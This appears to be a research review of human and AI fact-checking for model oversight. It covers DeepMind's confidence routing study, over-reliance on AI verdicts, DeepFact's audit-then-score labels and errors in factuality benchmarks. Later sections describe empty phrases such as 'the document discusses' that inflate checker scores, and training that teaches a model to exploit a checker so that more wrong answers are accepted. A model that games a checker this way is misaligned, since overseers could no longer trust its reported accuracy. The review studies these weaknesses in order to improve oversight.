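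*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a larger experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled text in subjective tasks, some with a language model's suggested labels. The suggestions made workers more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers scored the model against these labels, its F1 on some categories was up to 0.56 higher than against labels from unassisted people. Suggested labels are more direct than critiques, and factual questions have firmer answers than subjective ones, so the effect of critiques on accuracy ratings may be smaller. Jain and colleagues found over-reliance in fact-checking itself when raters saw the assistant's verdict with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning.

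## Google DeepMind's tests of an AI fact-checking assistant

Critic models such as CriticGPT show raters the errors in an answer. Google DeepMind's fact-checking assistant could also show raters only the web pages and quotes it had found and let them judge accuracy themselves. Jain and colleagues compared this with more extensive help. They also tested routing by confidence, in which people judge only the sentences where the checker's confidence is low.

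In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the study had results, Bridgers (2024) described the design as a kind of sandwich, in which the assistant is better at fact-checking than the lay raters but worse than expert fact-checkers. The researchers wanted to know whether the raters and the assistant together could get closer to the experts. They chose factuality partly because judgements of it are arguably more objective than judgements of quality or preference.

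### The sentences and the checker

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters judged one sentence at a time but could see the whole answer, which they often needed. In the researchers' example, a rater judging the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae" needs the previous sentence to know that the elements are phosphorus and nitrogen.

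Each reference label is the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers. If even one of them thought a sentence didn't need assessment, the researchers dropped it.

The checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks by a different group of skilled raters. For each sentence, its output included quotes from web pages, an explanation of whether they supported each claim, and a verdict. A sentence passed only if every claim in it passed.

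The checker ran 50 times on each sentence, and on average about 33 of those runs had the right format. Its confidence was the share of these correctly formatted runs that agreed with the majority. Since every run called the sentence either accurate or inaccurate, confidence could range only from 50 to 100 per cent.

### Where the 89.3 per cent comes from

In the first wave of the study, 475 people from Prolific rated the sentences without help, and each sentence got about 5.5 ratings. Individual ratings matched the reference label 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for the majority vote and 87.7 per cent for the checker.

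The researchers then accepted the checker's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62 per cent and used the raters' majority vote otherwise. The raters' votes decided 280 sentences and were right on 71.3 per cent of them, while the checker was right on 60.5 per cent. Total accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent. In the table, that figure is recalculated from the published percentages, so the counts could be off by one or two.

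| Checker's confidence | Sentences | Correct with checker alone | Correct with routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| 62% or below | 280 | 169 | 200 |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

The improvement depends on how many sentences go to people and how much better than the checker they are on those sentences:

gain = share sent to people × (people's accuracy − checker's accuracy)

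gain = 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

Both people and the checker were less accurate on these 280 sentences than on the full set. Routing worked because the checker's accuracy fell more.

The table also shows that routing limits total accuracy, because nobody reviewed the checker's confident verdicts and about 125 of them were wrong. Even if people had judged the other 280 sentences perfectly, total accuracy would have been only 93.5 per cent. But they had to rate just 15 per cent of the sentences, which makes routing much cheaper than having them rate everything.

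Jain and colleagues chose the 62 per cent threshold by comparing results on the same sentences they used to report accuracy, which tends to overstate accuracy. They acknowledge this. The choice probably didn't matter much, because a range of thresholds below 74 per cent also gave better results than the checker alone.

Routing also depends on confidence tracking accuracy, which it did fairly well here. For the 280 doubtful sentences, 50 to 62 per cent of the runs gave the majority verdict, which was right 60.5 per cent of the time. But *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that automatic judges' confidence often significantly overstates how often they are right. An overconfident checker using the same threshold would send fewer of its wrong verdicts to human review.

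### Quotes helped more than verdicts

In the second wave, the researchers tested whether the assistant could help people with the doubtful sentences, even though it was worse than people at judging them. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the assistant's output.

One group saw only the search queries and results, and another also saw the quotes the assistant had selected. Six groups saw various combinations of the assistant's evidence and reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. The last group saw two complete fact-checks of the same sentence, a "debate" in which one argued that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

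The table shows the accuracy of single ratings on the 280 doubtful sentences for five of the groups. The last two columns give accuracy separately for the sentences that the checker judged correctly and those it got wrong. The 45 per cent is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
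| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict agreed with the assistant most often when it was right, but when it was wrong, they did worse than chance. Jain and colleagues measure this over-reliance as the fall in accuracy, compared with unassisted raters, on sentences the assistant got wrong. They also found it in raters who saw the verdict and the assistant's confidence but no reasoning, and in raters who saw everything at once. Showing the verdict alone didn't cause a significant fall, but the groups were so small that this is weak evidence that it's harmless.

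Under-reliance is the opposite mistake: the rater gets a sentence wrong when the checker is right. Raters who saw only search results and quotes did this about 21 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for those who also saw the reasoning and verdict. Quotes still gave the best overall result, because they made raters more accurate when the checker was right and no less accurate when it was wrong.

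This may be because the assistant can reach a wrong verdict from good evidence. If it finds the right page but draws the wrong conclusion from it, a rater who sees only the quote may still interpret it correctly, while a rater who also sees the assistant's explanation may repeat the mistake. The researchers couldn't test this directly because they split the sentences by the assistant's final verdict, not by the quality of its evidence.

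Whether to show the verdict therefore depends on how often the checker is right. If c is the share of sentences it judges correctly, the table implies these accuracies:

with quotes = 79.3c + 64(1 − c)

with reasoning and verdict = 86c + 45(1 − c)

The two are equal when c is about 74 per cent. Above that, showing the verdict would give better results if raters kept relying on it to the same degree. But with routing, most of the sentences on which the verdict would help raters most no longer need a rater. People see only the sentences on which the checker does badly, and its accuracy on those was 60.5 per cent.

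### How firm the result for quotes is

Quotes were the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). But the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the unassisted group. If none had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 19 per cent chance of at least one p-value this low. That is only a rough estimate, because the comparisons share one unassisted group and so aren't independent.

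The size of the improvement is also slightly uncertain. The paper's text gives the unassisted accuracy as 67.3 per cent, but a figure caption gives 69.3, which would reduce the improvement from six points to four. The lower figure is probably right, since it fits the separate results for sentences the checker got right and those it got wrong.

A related test gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The researchers offered some new groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80 per cent of their ratings right. Accuracy in these groups was 68.9 per cent without help and 72.4 per cent with quotes, but the difference wasn't significant.

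On the sentences that the checker got wrong, the bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy from about 61 to 67 per cent. But raters who saw the assistant's full explanation and verdict still over-relied on them, even with money at stake, so carelessness is probably not the only cause of over-reliance.

The debate helped raters less than the quotes did, and its results did not differ significantly from those with no help. Raters may have ignored it. It contained twice as much text as the next longest kind of help, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides. The result is little evidence of how well longer debates, or models trained to debate, would work.

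None of the nine kinds of help saved raters time. Raters were slowest when they saw search results without selected quotes, perhaps because they had more to read. An assistant that improves accuracy can therefore make each rating take longer.

### An experiment in which explanations did less harm

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found less of a problem with explanations. They showed 208 people from Prolific eight claims each, along with an AI system's verdict on each claim and the system's level of certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open two evidence documents, and some also saw a written explanation. They then decided whether to use the system's verdict or ask for more research.

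Participants who saw no explanation accepted 35.5 per cent of wrong verdicts. Those who saw an explanation of the verdict accepted 39.5 per cent, and those who saw an explanation of why the system was uncertain accepted 32.1 per cent. These differences weren't significant, and Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause over-reliance when people have the evidence at hand.

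This contradicts the DeepMind result less than it first seems to. Everyone in the experiment saw the verdict and the system's certainty, so the experiment couldn't test the effect of hiding them. Participants could also ask for more research when in doubt, which is easier than working out the right answer.

The explanations led people to read less of the evidence. Without an explanation, 83 per cent of participants opened every evidence document, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who got one. People seem to rely on explanations partly in place of the evidence, which is safe only if the explanations describe it correctly.

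### The rise to 91.3 per cent

The ten groups in the second wave were too small to give each sentence enough ratings for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues ran a larger test of search results and quotes, with 264 people. On the 280 doubtful sentences, individual ratings were right 75.1 per cent of the time and the majority vote was right 84.5 per cent of the time. Using the majority votes for these sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent, the best result in the study.

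The researchers compare this with unassisted raters' 89.3 per cent, a statistically significant difference of two points. But the unassisted ratings came from the first wave, and the larger test had no unassisted group. Earlier participants could take part again, so many of the raters may have had practice. The researchers acknowledge that this could also have contributed to the high accuracy.

A fairer estimate compares groups that worked at the same time. In the second wave, quotes raised the accuracy of single ratings on the doubtful sentences by six points. Those sentences are 15 per cent of the total, so this would add about 0.9 points to overall accuracy, less than half of the reported difference. Majority voting could make the effect larger or smaller.

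### What changed when raters had practice

The third wave gives a better idea of how much practice can improve ratings. The researchers invited the same pool of raters to judge all 1,918 sentences, with a new unassisted group and three groups that had different kinds of help. Individual unassisted ratings were right 82.7 per cent of the time, up from 75.1 per cent in the first wave.

The majority vote also improved, and was right 85.8 per cent of the time in the third wave. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper's main text gives 80.6 per cent for the first wave, while an appendix gives 84.7, which would make the improvement only about one point. The practised crowd was still less accurate than the checker.

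Practice could easily explain the better ratings, and some raters had also worked on other teams' factuality tasks. But the researchers compared whole groups rather than following individual raters, so better or more interested raters may have been more likely to come back. Raters may also have taken more time, since they completed about 25 ratings an hour in the first wave and 13 in the third. Three of the four groups in the third wave had an assistant, which slows people down, so it isn't clear how much slower the unassisted raters were.

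The table shows total accuracy with routing in the third wave, using majority votes. The middle column shows the majority vote's accuracy on the doubtful sentences. These figures are estimates calculated from the totals and could be off by about a point.

| What raters saw | Majority vote on the 280 | Total with routing |
|---|---|---|
| No help | About 78% | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotes | About 80% | 90.5% |
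| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | About 71% | 89.3% |
| The same, with confidence | About 69% | 88.9% |

Quotes no longer made a significant difference. Unassisted raters reached 90.3 per cent with routing, so half of the earlier rise from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent appeared without help. They had fewer ratings per sentence, about 3.6 compared with 5.5 in the first wave, which should have made their majority votes less reliable.

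Showing raters the assistant's full output, including the checker's confidence, significantly reduced the accuracy of single ratings on the doubtful sentences, from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent. It also seems to have removed the benefit of majority voting. Without help, voting raised accuracy on these sentences from 74 to about 78 per cent. With the full output, accuracy was about 70 per cent for both single ratings and majority votes. One would expect this if the assistant led many raters into the same mistakes, which voting can't cancel.

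So a developer who tests an assistant on new raters can't assume that it will still help them a few months later. Search results and quotes are the safest choice on this evidence, since they helped the less practised raters and didn't harm the more practised ones. But once raters are good at the task, the assistant may only slow them down.

### Routing with newer models

Each wave reused the same sentences and checker verdicts, so the third wave can't show whether routing would work on other material. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a follow-up that Jain also directed. They used questions from eight datasets, including long documents, science problems and conversations with deceptive assistants. They had GPT-5-mini answer each question 20 times, and they set the routing thresholds on 40 per cent of the questions and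 tested them on the rest.

The model alone was right on 68.9 per cent of the 952 test questions, and routing raised this to 69.3 per cent. The difference is about four questions, which is far too small to distinguish from chance.

The most relevant dataset is FACTS Search, a set of factual questions that require web searches. Routing raised accuracy on it from 86.7 to 88.3 per cent, almost the same gain as in the DeepMind study, but that is three more correct answers out of 180 test questions. The questions that people got right and the model got wrong were all simple and could be answered by a direct search, such as which of Catherine Deneuve's films is the oldest. People did worse when they had to connect several facts.

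The follow-up also found signs that raters relied too much on the model. On questions where the model had low confidence, Xu and colleagues showed some raters its two most likely answers with short explanations. This improved their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's own answer was right, but when it was wrong, the improvement was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

Routing to people also helps less as models improve. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5-mini was right 98.3 per cent of the time and the raters' majority vote 81.7 per cent. The researchers left this dataset out of the routing tests because routing could improve accuracy very little. The DeepMind checker used a much older model, so lay raters would probably outperform a current one on fewer sentences. Jain and colleagues expect people to stay useful for other reasons, including judgements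 about values.

Doubtful cases can go to another AI model instead of to people. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a fast, cheap AI judge and sent the cases it was unsure about to a slower one that reasons at length. With a threshold fixed in advance, the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on 1,610 pairs of answers, and cost 41 per cent as much. In a later test on new material it only matched GPT-6, and routing worked less well when a misleading style made the worse answer look better. Still, developers now have to consider whether lay raters would give a better second opinion on a doubtful claim than a stronger model would.

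### How the scoring affects the comparison

All the DeepMind figures are for single sentences, which the researchers chose because reliable labels were easier to collect for them. If errors were independent, a method that judges 89.3 per cent of sentences correctly would judge every sentence in a ten-sentence answer correctly only 32 per cent of the time, rising to 40 per cent for a method with 91.3 per cent accuracy. Judging sentences separately also can't detect when an answer misleads by leaving out something important.

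The scoring favored the checker over the human raters. Raters could say that they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, but the researchers asked them to avoid this answer and always counted it as wrong. The checker never gave that answer, so it could score points by guessing.

Counting "unsupported" as inaccurate makes the two verdicts hard to tell apart when there is no evidence either way, which may explain some of the checker's low confidence. If its runs found no evidence but gave different verdicts, more research by people wouldn't settle which verdict is right.

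The reference labels matter most for the 280 doubtful sentences, because the whole benefit of routing comes from those sentences. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate. But the first wave's improvement from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent is only about 31 sentences, so a few wrong labels could change it a lot. If a page misled both the trained fact-checkers and the lay raters while the checker got the sentence right, the raters would be scored as right and the checker as wrong. If this happened on 16 of the 280 sentences, the raters would have had no real advantage over the checker. Wrong labels could equally have favoured the checker, in which case routing helped more than reported.

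## DeepFact: expert labels that did not hold up

Studies that score raters or checkers against human labels must assume the labels are right. In the DeepMind study, 16 wrong labels among the doubtful sentences could have wiped out the raters' advantage over the checker. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how often experts label difficult material correctly.

DeepFact used deep research reports, which are long documents that an AI agent writes after searching and reading many sources. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a single difficult claim can take hours to check.

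### Planted errors in the experts' own fields

The experts were doctoral students in fields such as public health, control theory and environmental engineering. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper on their subject as first author. Each expert wrote six research questions, AI systems wrote reports answering them, and the expert picked the three reports they felt most confident judging. The test set has 15 reports, which implies only five experts. They judged about 40 claims per report and knew that full payment depended on passing a hidden test.

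For that test, the researchers mixed in claims with known answers. To make an unsupported claim, they took a real sentence from a report and introduced an error modelled on mistakes that AI systems make. One altered sentence swapped the findings of two soil studies. Another changed the share of bacterial cells carrying a resistance gene from one in 1,000 to one in 300. A third called persistence the primary factor behind language learners' listening scores, when the study had described it as one of several. To find supported claims, the researchers looked for narrow statements with a clear citation, then had a language model and a person confirm that the source backed them.

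This method needs little expertise, because the researchers only have to confirm that their change made the sentence wrong. When they later showed the experts how they made the hidden items, the experts agreed with 99.3 per cent of the answers.

Before that, working alone, the experts had got only 60.8 per cent of the hidden items right.

### What always answering "unsupported" would score

The researchers aimed for four unsupported items to every supported one, and 120 of the 143 hidden items in the test set were altered claims. A rater who called everything unsupported would therefore have scored 84 per cent, far above the experts.

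That rater would be useless on real claims, most of which are supported. Because the test had 120 planted errors and only 23 supported items, the experts' score of 60.8 per cent, or 87 correct answers, mostly reflects how many errors they missed. If they accepted all 23 supported items, they caught 64 errors, or 53 per cent. If they wrongly rejected all 23, they caught 87, or 73 per cent. They therefore missed at least a quarter of the errors, but the test shows very little about how often they reject true claims.

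Huang and colleagues don't spell out how they scored experts on the hidden items. Experts could label a claim supported, inconclusive or contradicted. When scoring checkers, the researchers merged the last two into "unsupported", and they probably did the same for the experts. If they didn't, some experts may have noticed a problem but lost the point for confusing "inconclusive" with "contradicted".

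Catching some of the errors also depends more on patience than on knowledge. An expert on resistance genes in soil could still miss an error by not opening both papers to check which one reported which finding.

### Letting a model challenge the label

Huang and colleagues address this by making the labels revisable, using a procedure they call audit-then-score. Each claim in the test set has a label and a written reason for that label. When a new model's verdict differs from the label, the model submits its verdict with evidence. An auditor compares the two arguments and changes the label if the model's is stronger. The researchers then score the model against the updated labels.

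Suppose a test set labels as true the claim that Edith Crane designed the Marlow Street library, because a local website credits her. A checker that finds drawings signed by her business partner and rejects the claim loses a point if the label is fixed. Audit-then-score lets the checker submit the drawings as evidence, and the label can change before the checker is scored.

The same experts acted as auditors for three successively stronger checkers. The first was SmolAgents, a general-purpose research agent running on GPT-4.1. The others were two versions of the researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1 and then GPT-5. The experts didn't know how good each checker was, and were told that both its verdicts and their own could be wrong. The counts in the table are recalculated from the published percentages.

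| Stage | Hidden items correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 87 of 143 | 60.8% |
| After auditing SmolAgents | 115 of 143 | 80.4% |
| After auditing DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 122 of 143 | 85.3% |
| After auditing DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 130 of 143 | 90.9% |
| Calling everything unsupported | 120 of 143 | 83.9% |

The three audits together took only about a third of the experts' total time because they covered just the disputed claims. The experts examined all 621 claims in the first round, then 361, 247 and 182 in the next three. When the researchers simulated auditing a random three-quarters of the disputes, final accuracy was still 89.5 per cent.

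### Judgement, suspicion or deference

The rise to 90.9 per cent could mean that experts judge better when they have two arguments to compare, or that they gave in to checkers that happened to be right increasingly often. Huang and colleagues report enough detail to test this for the first audit.

| Expert at first | SmolAgents | Items | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
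| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts clearly didn't follow SmolAgents blindly. They got 115 items right, whereas copying it would have got them 104, or 73 per cent. When it was wrong, they kept 19 of their 23 correct verdicts. The lay raters in the DeepMind study did much worse when they saw a wrong verdict and its reasoning, but they were judging the sentence for the first time, while these experts had already reached their own verdict.

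Overall, the experts ended up with the right answer in 51 of the 63 disagreements, but they could have done equally well just by becoming more suspicious, without good judgement. If the disagreements contained the same share of altered claims as the whole hidden set, always choosing "unsupported" would have been right in about 53 of them.

The experts ended up labelling only 27 per cent of the unaltered test claims unsupported, so they were probably not extremely suspicious. But a milder shift towards strictness would also raise the score on this hidden set, and ruling that out would require separate results for the supported and altered items.

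There is no such breakdown for the later audits, but we can roughly estimate the upper limit on how often the experts deferred to DeepFact-Eval in the last one. That audit involved 182 disputed claims, and the GPT-5 version of DeepFact-Eval still disagreed with about 79 of the final labels. If its verdicts were the same in both cases, the experts sided with it in at most 103 disputes and rejected more than four in ten of its challenges. This doesn't show whether they rejected the right ones.

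The checker's strength clearly matters a lot, whoever does the judging. Huang and colleagues also had the three AI systems audit one another, and every pairing did better on the hidden items than the audited system had alone. A weaker system auditing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse. The researchers conclude that the available evidence limits accuracy more than the auditor's skill does. If so, the experts' later gains probably came mostly from better evidence.

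Like the human checks of OpenAI's grader, the procedure can't catch mistakes that both sides share. No label improved in the 16 cases where the expert and SmolAgents were both wrong.

### The checker against SAFE and others

DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for the context of a claim, then searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It then queries each document with detailed questions about the claim, and searches again if it lacks evidence. The table compares it with other checkers, all running on GPT-4.1. FIRE searches repeatedly until it reaches a confident verdict, and GPT-Researcher is a general research agent that Huang and colleagues repurposed as a checker.

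| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims it accepted | Accepted claims that were supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |

These figures imply that about 61 per cent of the test claims are supported, so accepting every claim would score higher than VeriScore, SAFE and FIRE. GPT-Researcher came fairly close to this, accepting about nine claims in ten.

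SAFE and VeriScore work from search snippets, which are rarely enough to check a technical claim whose evidence is spread across a paper. The scoring was also strict, because the researchers counted a whole sentence as unsupported if any of its claims failed. Accepting 85 per cent of true claims would be a respectable result on single claims. But if its errors are independent, a checker with that rate will pass a true sentence with five claims only 44 per cent of the time, which is close to SAFE's 40.6 per cent.

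The final scoring also favored DeepFact-Eval. Experts had already audited its challenges and changed labels when they found its evidence stronger. Huang and colleagues did not run this step for SAFE, VeriScore or FIRE because none of them beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden items. This difference probably inflates DeepFact-Eval's 27.5-point lead over SAFE, but is unlikely to explain all of it, because the labels also became more accurate on hidden items that nobody could change to suit a checker.

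Cost is the main practical drawback of DeepFact-Eval. It costs about $1.16 per claim, so checking a report with 300 claims would cost roughly $350. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to $0.21 per claim, but it also lowers the accuracy to 76.3 per cent.

DeepFact-Eval can also wrongly accept a claim because of a secondhand description. One report said that some researchers had proposed training special reward models to evaluate long texts. DeepFact-Eval accepted this because a paper described an earlier study that way. The human annotator looked up the earlier study and found that it did not involve training such a model.

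### Wrong and ambiguous labels in standard test sets

Deep research reports are unusually hard to check, but researchers have also found wrong labels in test sets with much easier claims. One of these, Factcheck-Bench, labels as false the statement that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy.

Huang and colleagues compared DeepFact-Eval with the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and found 29 disagreements in 188 claims. In 12 of them, the evidence supplied with the claim didn't support SciFact's label. Experts could settle 10 of the other 17, and they preferred DeepFact-Eval's explanation in four. On this basis, the researchers raised their estimate of DeepFact-Eval's accuracy from 84.6 to 94.7 per cent. However, they reviewed only the disagreements, so the estimate could only rise.

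Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) ran a broader check in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They collected 1,749 examples, each labeled for whether a document supports a statement, from 14 test sets. Four language models judged the examples, and wherever a model disagreed with the label, three AI judges reviewed its reasoning. If all three found the reasoning sound, two of the researchers examined the example.

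Of the 344 examples reviewed this way, 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and 68 were clear mistakes by the model. So about four out of five apparent model errors in this group were problems with the test.

Ambiguity often came from missing context or background knowledge. In one example, a reader had to know that "Red Devils" and "United" both refer to the football club Manchester United. In others, it was unclear whether a figure of 1000.3 in the document supports a figure of 1000 in the statement.

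Wrong and ambiguous examples made up about 16 per cent of the collection. Seo and colleagues had already filtered out many unverifiable statements and balanced the labels, so they warn against applying that figure to the original test sets. They also didn't examine the other 1,405 examples by hand, so some errors probably remain.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of checkers. The table gives macro-F1 scores for the top five.

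| Checker | Original labels | After corrections | Ambiguous examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, ranked second partly because it matched the original labels on ambiguous examples more often than the large general models did. On the corrected set, it fell behind, mostly because of claims that require several steps of reasoning.

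The selection method may exaggerate this shift. An example could be corrected or removed only if a large general model had disagreed with its label, and models of the same kind tend to make similar judgements. The cleaning therefore helps large general models more than a specialised model like MiniCheck. Seo and colleagues left the four models used for selection out of the ranking, which removes the most direct form of this bias but not all of it.

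### Similar scores, different errors

Bad labels don't explain all the checkers' mistakes. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared five checkers on 11 test sets, which they divided into 14. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects.

The two best checkers, GPT-4 Turbo and the specialised Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had nearly the same score, at 76.2 and 77.4 per cent, but they often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap by dividing the number of claims that both checkers flagged by the number that at least one flagged. If each flags 30 claims and 20 are the same, the overlap is 20 out of 40, or 50 per cent. For these two checkers, the overlap was below 50 per cent on five of the 14 sets. Two developers studying the same model's errors could therefore get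 quite different lists if they used different checkers.

Two checkers with similar scores can also have opposite weaknesses. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68 per cent of supported claims and rejected 53 per cent of unsupported ones. The two figures were nearly reversed for Bespoke-MiniCheck.

This makes estimates of a model's error rate unreliable. On one set of summaries, GPT-4 Turbo's estimate of the best summariser's error rate was about 12 points too low, while the estimate from another checker with the same balanced accuracy was about 11 points too high. The errors grow when a checker judges whole answers, because one wrong verdict on a claim can change the verdict on the answer.

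Comparisons between models were more reliable. GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26 per cent of pairs on average and Bespoke-MiniCheck 20 per cent, but all of these mistakes concerned whether a difference was statistically significant. When human labels showed that one model was significantly better than another, neither checker ranked the worse model significantly higher.

Godbole and Jia also tested a partial remedy. They adjusted Bespoke-MiniCheck's confidence threshold for accepting a claim so that its estimated error rate on one model's answers matched the rate from human labels. With the same threshold, the average error in its estimates for five other models' answers to search questions fell from 14.4 to 3.4 points. But when they chose the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, the error rose to 20.2 points. A developer who wants a trustworthy hallucination rate therefore has to tune the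 threshold for that directly, which requires some human labels.

The study assumes that those labels are accurate, which is a weak point. The 11 test sets are among the 14 in which Seo and colleagues found mistakes, so some of the checkers' apparent errors were probably correct verdicts. The disagreement between checkers doesn't depend on the labels, though. When two checkers give opposite verdicts on the same claim and document, at least one is wrong unless the claim is ambiguous. The checkers date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may agree more often.

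### Copied wording and empty phrases

Godbole and Jia found that a checker's verdict depends partly on how much of a claim's wording comes from the document. Suppose a newspaper reports that "the library reopened six months after the 1953 flood". The claim "the library reopened two years after the 1953 flood" repeats nearly every word but gets the length of the closure wrong. The claim "flooding shut the building for half a year" is correct but shares almost no wording with the source.

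The checkers tended to accept too many unsupported claims with copied wording and reject too many supported claims in fresh wording. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied the most wording. Checkers that read a long document in pieces also had trouble with claims that combine facts from different parts of it, because no single piece supports the whole claim.

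Small changes of wording can also affect a score when the facts stay the same. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) took summaries that contained an error and compared the effect of correcting it with the effect of edits that left the facts alone, such as paraphrasing. Only the correction should change a good checker's score. But for several of the six checkers they tested, some of the harmless edits changed the score about as much as the correction did. Corrections barely changed the scores from QuestEval, one of the six.

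The researchers then looked for phrases that raise scores by themselves. They searched the highest-scoring summaries for common word pairs and chose "the document discusses", which gives no information about a document's content. Adding it to the end of a summary raised the scores of four checkers by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as correcting a real error. Adding a sentence to say that the summary agreed with the document had a similar effect. In one case, chosen because it was striking, this kind of sentence raised the score of a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date from 0.33 to 0.76.

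The four vulnerable checkers were all smaller models trained to compare texts, including a version of MiniCheck. GPT-4o mini, which was simply instructed to rate each summary's consistency with its source, was hardly affected. A system like VeriScore would probably discard such an added phrase when it extracts claims, so the trick wouldn't work there in the same form.

But GPT-4o mini had a different weakness, because it sometimes relied on facts from its training instead of the document. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with Wikipedia articles and altered versions that stated false facts. With the original articles, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2 per cent of cases. With the altered articles, in about 3 per cent of cases it gave the higher score to a summary that was true in the real world but contradicted the article. That is still rare, and it would even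 help when a page is false. It leads to wrong scores when the document is right and the model's training data is out of date, as when a page reports an event that happened after the model was trained.

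## When factuality training can do without lay judgement

Lay raters, experts and checkers all make mistakes, so a developer can't choose between them by asking which one is reliable. The practical question is whether adding lay accuracy ratings would make the reward better. A developer can leave them out if four conditions hold:

1. The checker is more accurate than the available raters on the claims in question.
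2. Its sources cover those claims.
3. Training doesn't teach the model to exploit the checker's mistakes.
4. Somebody can still detect when the checker is wrong.

If lay raters are more accurate than the checker, their ratings improve the reward directly. But if the checker lacks sources, the model learns to exploit it during training, or nobody can tell when it fails, then better sources, a second checker or professional fact-checkers may work better than lay raters.

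### Average accuracy and the hard remainder

On average, the DeepMind checker met the first condition. But Jain and colleagues found that the raters' majority vote did better on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was low (71.3 per cent against 60.5).

To see what this means for training, suppose that each accepted claim earns one point. If a judge accepts a share a of true claims and a share b of false ones, a true claim earns a − b more than a false one on average. For a judge with the same accuracy p on both kinds of claim:

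a − b = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

On the doubtful sentences, this gap is 0.21 for the checker and 0.43 for the raters, so the raters separate true from false about twice as strongly. On the other 1,638 sentences, the checker was right 92.4 per cent of the time and its gap is 0.85.

A developer who only needs a training signal can also skip the sentences the checker is unsure about. The remaining verdicts would be slightly more reliable than the study's best combination of people and checker, which was right on 91.3 per cent of all sentences. But skipped sentences carry no penalty, so the model might learn to write more of them.

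A checker can also be more accurate than lay raters and still be too inaccurate to train on. On the research reports in the DeepFact study, SAFE was right only 55.9 per cent of the time. Lay raters might do worse, since experts missed at least a quarter of the planted errors in their own fields.

### How much depends on the sources

Almost a third of the checkable claims in JSFactCheckBench had no settled verdict, so the second condition often fails for ordinary questions. Developers can hide this problem by training only on well-documented subjects. The training data for the binary reward excluded questions with fewer than three reliable pages, which gave the checker enough evidence but left the model with little practice on obscure subjects.

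The choice of evidence source can also matter more than the training method. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five factuality-training methods and compared them on the same starting model. Changing either the evidence source or the language model that judged the answers affected the scores more than any of the methods did.

### What training does to a checker's accuracy

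Developers usually measure a checker's accuracy on ordinary answers, but training produces answers that the model has adapted to please the checker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets out the problem formally for a checker that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Training raises the total chance of acceptance:

chance of acceptance = chance of a correct answer + chance of an accepted wrong answer

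The reward is the same whichever term grows. Here is an invented example with 100 answers before and after training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 60 | 62 |
| Wrong but accepted | 4 | 30 |
| Wrong and rejected | 36 | 8 |

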